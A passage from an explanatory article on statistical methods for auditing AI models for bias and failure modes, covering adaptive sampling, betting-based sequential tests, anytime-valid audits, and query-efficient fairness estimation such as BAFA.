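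4. A callback for one of these makes discrimination unlikely, though she may send another application to check. If none of them gets a callback, she keeps going until she has enough evidence to open an investigation or decides to stop.

The fixed design sent four applications of each race to every job, or eight in total. The adaptive auditor found a similar share of the discriminating jobs with fewer than three applications per job, and without more false accusations. An auditor who had to send three of each race before adapting still needed 6.3 applications per job. The adaptive auditor saved applications mainly by abandoning unresponsive jobs and jobs that called Black applicants back. Sending fewer applications also makes employers less likely to notice the experiment.

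Both designs detected only about 14% of the discriminating jobs. The result also comes from a simulation in which the auditor knows from a pilot how common and how severe discrimination is. If the pilot estimates are wrong, she may give up on the wrong jobs.

The saving would be smaller for a subtle bias. When the odds differ by a factor of 36, a single callback can nearly clear an employer. In the running example, a single pick of B lowers the odds of bias by only 4%, so the auditor needs many hundreds of answers before she can drop a country.

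### How adaptive choices distort an ordinary test

An auditor who uses earlier answers to decide where to send more queries can't rely on an ordinary significance test that includes those earlier answers. Suppose the model is neutral in all 20 countries. The auditor sends 1,000 queries to each, chooses the country where the model picked A most often, sends 1,000 more there, and applies the ordinary 5% test to all 2,000 answers from that country. She will report bias in about a third of such audits, because she chose the country for its lopsided first 1,000 answers. If she tests only the 1,000 new answers, the rate falls to 5%.

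Neglecting some groups also distorts the results. In *Challenges in Statistical Analysis of Data Collected by a Bandit Algorithm*, Williams, Nogas and colleagues (2021) examined experiments in which an algorithm gives more participants whichever option has done better so far. An option that starts badly by chance gets few further trials, so its average stays too low. With two equally good options, the false positive rate of a standard test rose from 5% to as much as 13%. When the options had success rates of 45% and 55%, power fell from 80% to 56% because the worse option had too few participants for a reliable comparison.

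Correcting the analysis afterwards was only partly successful. Reweighting the data reduced the bias in the averages but hardly changed the error rates. Williams and colleagues also simulated the algorithm to find the correct threshold, which restored the 5% false positive rate but left power at only 17%. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates how much common algorithms of this type distort the averages and the Z-statistic. *Demonstration Experiments* (2026) develops two test statistics that remain valid when the experimenter picks groups strategically.

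Betting avoids the problem because, if the model is neutral, a bet on the next answer is fair whichever country the auditor picks, as long as she picks it and sets the stake before seeing the answer. The games for the other countries are paused until she returns to them. She can therefore choose countries on any hunch, and the threshold of $400 still keeps the false positive rate at 5%.

In *Sample-Efficient Multiple Testing with Adaptive Data Collection*, Lin, Ma and colleagues (2026) use this freedom to find all the biased groups with few queries. Their method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accusations that are false. With 20 countries and a limit of 5%, the auditor may accuse several countries at once if each of their games has reached $400 divided by the number accused. To accuse four countries, for example, the auditor needs $100 in each game instead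 of the $400 needed to accuse one. At a rate of 52%, reaching $100 takes about 5,760 queries per country, compared with 7,490 to reach $400.

The auditor chooses the next country by giving each one a random score, centred on the average growth of its game per query, and querying the country with the highest score. Scores vary more for countries with few queries, so a country with an unlucky start still gets further chances. Once the auditor has accused a country, she stops querying it, so she never has to withdraw an accusation. In the simulations, this method needed far fewer queries than equal sampling to find the same share of the true effects.

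An auditor who only has to show that the model is biased somewhere doesn't need 20 games. She can carry a single dollar from country to country and report bias when it reaches $20, since every bet is fair if the model is neutral everywhere. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) studies audits of this kind, in which only one group can be queried at a time. A single game needs no correction for testing 20 countries, but the auditor still has to use queries to search for the biased one. After 1,000 queries per country, the biased country has the highest share of picks for A only about 30% of the time. After 4,000 per country, or 80,000 in total, it still leads only 73% of the time.

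### Audits that hunt for failures

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026), the auditor has no list of groups, so she invents subgroups as she goes along and bets against them. (This is a different Zhou from the author of the study on repeated runs.) A subgroup counts as a failure mode if it makes up at least a minimum share of all cases, 5% in the experiments, and the system's average score on it is below a required level.

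The audit tests two null hypotheses at once:

- The model's null is that no failure mode exists. Rejecting it means that the system has failed.
- The auditor's null is that her strategy will settle on a failure mode within a budget of m observations. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this particular audit.

Both hypotheses cannot be true at once, so each test can use the full 5% without a correction.

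The auditor can report a failure at any time, but Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully declare a pass before the budget is used up. Suppose an audit has found nothing after 30 of 40 observations. A second audit could make the same choices and receive the same answers up to that point, then find a failure mode with its 40th observation. A test cannot distinguish the two audits at observation 30, and it may wrongly pass the second in at most 5% of cases, so it can pass the first at that point in at most 5% of cases too. The auditor can begin to collect evidence for a pass only from observation m onwards.

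How strongly a pass suggests that a system has no failure mode also depends on how well the auditor searches. If her strategy is certain to find any existing failure mode eventually, then as her budget grows without limit, a pass approaches proof that there is none. A pass is only weak evidence if her strategy is poor. In the experiments, auditors who divided their queries evenly among known subgroups, or fixed their strategy after a small pilot, often passed systems that had a failure mode.

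While the auditor searches for the biased subgroup, she loses money betting on unbiased ones, as happens early in an audit of a model that becomes biased only later. The method that performed best divides the initial dollar among all possible times to start betting. The money reserved for later starts is not at risk during the search, and once betting starts with each part, the auditor adjusts its stakes to the observed failure rate.

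The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions from a test called GPQA. The researchers simulated a system's answers by assigning each question a probability of a correct answer, and made the system fail in chemistry. The required accuracy was 85%. In the three versions with a failure mode, accuracy in chemistry was 25–40%, 50–75% or 60–77%, depending on the level of the questions. An adaptive auditor, which used small neural networks to predict where the system would fail, found these failures more often than the auditors with a fixed strategy. An "oracle" that was given the failing subgroup from the start needed as few as 15 to 25 observations.

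The paper's claim that an audit can reach a verdict with about 20 observations depends on those accuracies. If accuracy in chemistry were 83%, 2 percentage points below the requirement, even an oracle with the ideal stake would need about 1,980 observations on average, and the experiment allowed at most 250.

The second experiment audited a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories. The system agreed with them 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories, and 11 categories were below the required 83%. The adaptive auditor was not told which categories were weak, but it learned to concentrate its queries on them. The best betting method again detected the failure most often. This experiment is better evidence than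 the simulation that the search works in practice, though here too the failure was large, with the worst category 25 points below the requirement.

### Estimating a gap with fewer queries

Choosing queries adaptively can also help an auditor measure a gap whose location is already known. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) study how to estimate the difference in acceptance rates between two groups to within an error of ε. Random sampling requires a number of queries proportional to 1/ε². They ask how many fewer queries the auditor would need if she knew which family of models the audited one belongs to and the makeup of the applicant population.

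Each answer then rules out every model in the family that would have answered differently. The auditor tracks the largest and smallest gaps among the remaining models and stops when they differ by at most 2ε. For a model that adds up d weighted features and compares the total with zero, the number of queries under favourable conditions is proportional to d × ln(1/ε). Ignoring constants, ten features and an error of 1 point require about 46 queries, compared with 10,000 for random sampling. Halving the error raises these numbers to 53 and 40,000.

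The inverse-square law does not apply here because the model always gives the same answer to the same case, and an auditor can infer from its answer about one applicant how it treats similar ones. Neither is true in the running example, where the model chooses at random, picking A 52% of the time.

Yan and Zhang also show how to protect an estimate from later manipulation. Suppose an auditor queries a random half of the applicants in one group. If the company's model is flexible enough, the company can keep those answers and change the model's decisions on the other half, which could shift the gap by up to 50 points. In a manipulation-proof audit, the auditor chooses cases so that every model in the family that agrees with the recorded answers has nearly the same gap. The best deterministic method for choosing them takes too much computation to be practical, so Yan and Zhang give a faster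 randomised method that needs moderately more queries.

BAFA, Hartmann and colleagues' method, adapts this approach to language models, where there are far too many possible models to search. It trains two small language models to imitate all the scores observed so far, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and one with the smallest. It then queries the cases that the two models score most differently. The gap is measured in AUC, the probability that the system scores a random positive case, such as a toxic comment, above a random negative one.

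The table shows how many queries BAFA and stratified sampling each took before their average error over 20 runs fell below the target. Stratified sampling draws cases at random within each group.

| Audited system | Target error | BAFA | Stratified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech classifier, planted gap of 0.14 | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Hate speech classifier, planted gap of 0.14 | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
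| GPT-4.1-mini judging occupations, gap of 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini judging occupations, gap of 0.02 to 0.045 | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row comes from a system that the researchers deliberately made very biased, and the stratified sampling figure is imprecise, with an interval from 1,268 to 7,652. On the commercial model, BAFA's saving was about fivefold for the strict target and under a third for the loose one, and BAFA was less accurate than random sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries. An error of 0.02 is as large as the smallest gaps in that model, so even an audit that met the strict target would not always show that a gap exists.

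The counts also depend on the true gap, which a real auditor would not know. The researchers used it to see when the error fell below the target, whereas an auditor has to rely on the width of BAFA's interval. The method needs a large pool of cases with correct answers and group labels, a numerical score from the system for each query, and considerable computing power to retrain the imitations.

For the hate speech classifier, BAFA's interval contained the true gap more than 95% of the time. Coverage was lower for GPT-4.1-mini, which the small imitations resemble less. Hartmann and colleagues warn that such intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true gap, so a company could reasonably dispute an accusation based on one. The auditor can still use BAFA to decide which gap to pursue, and then test that gap on new, randomly chosen cases with the ordinary threshold of $20.
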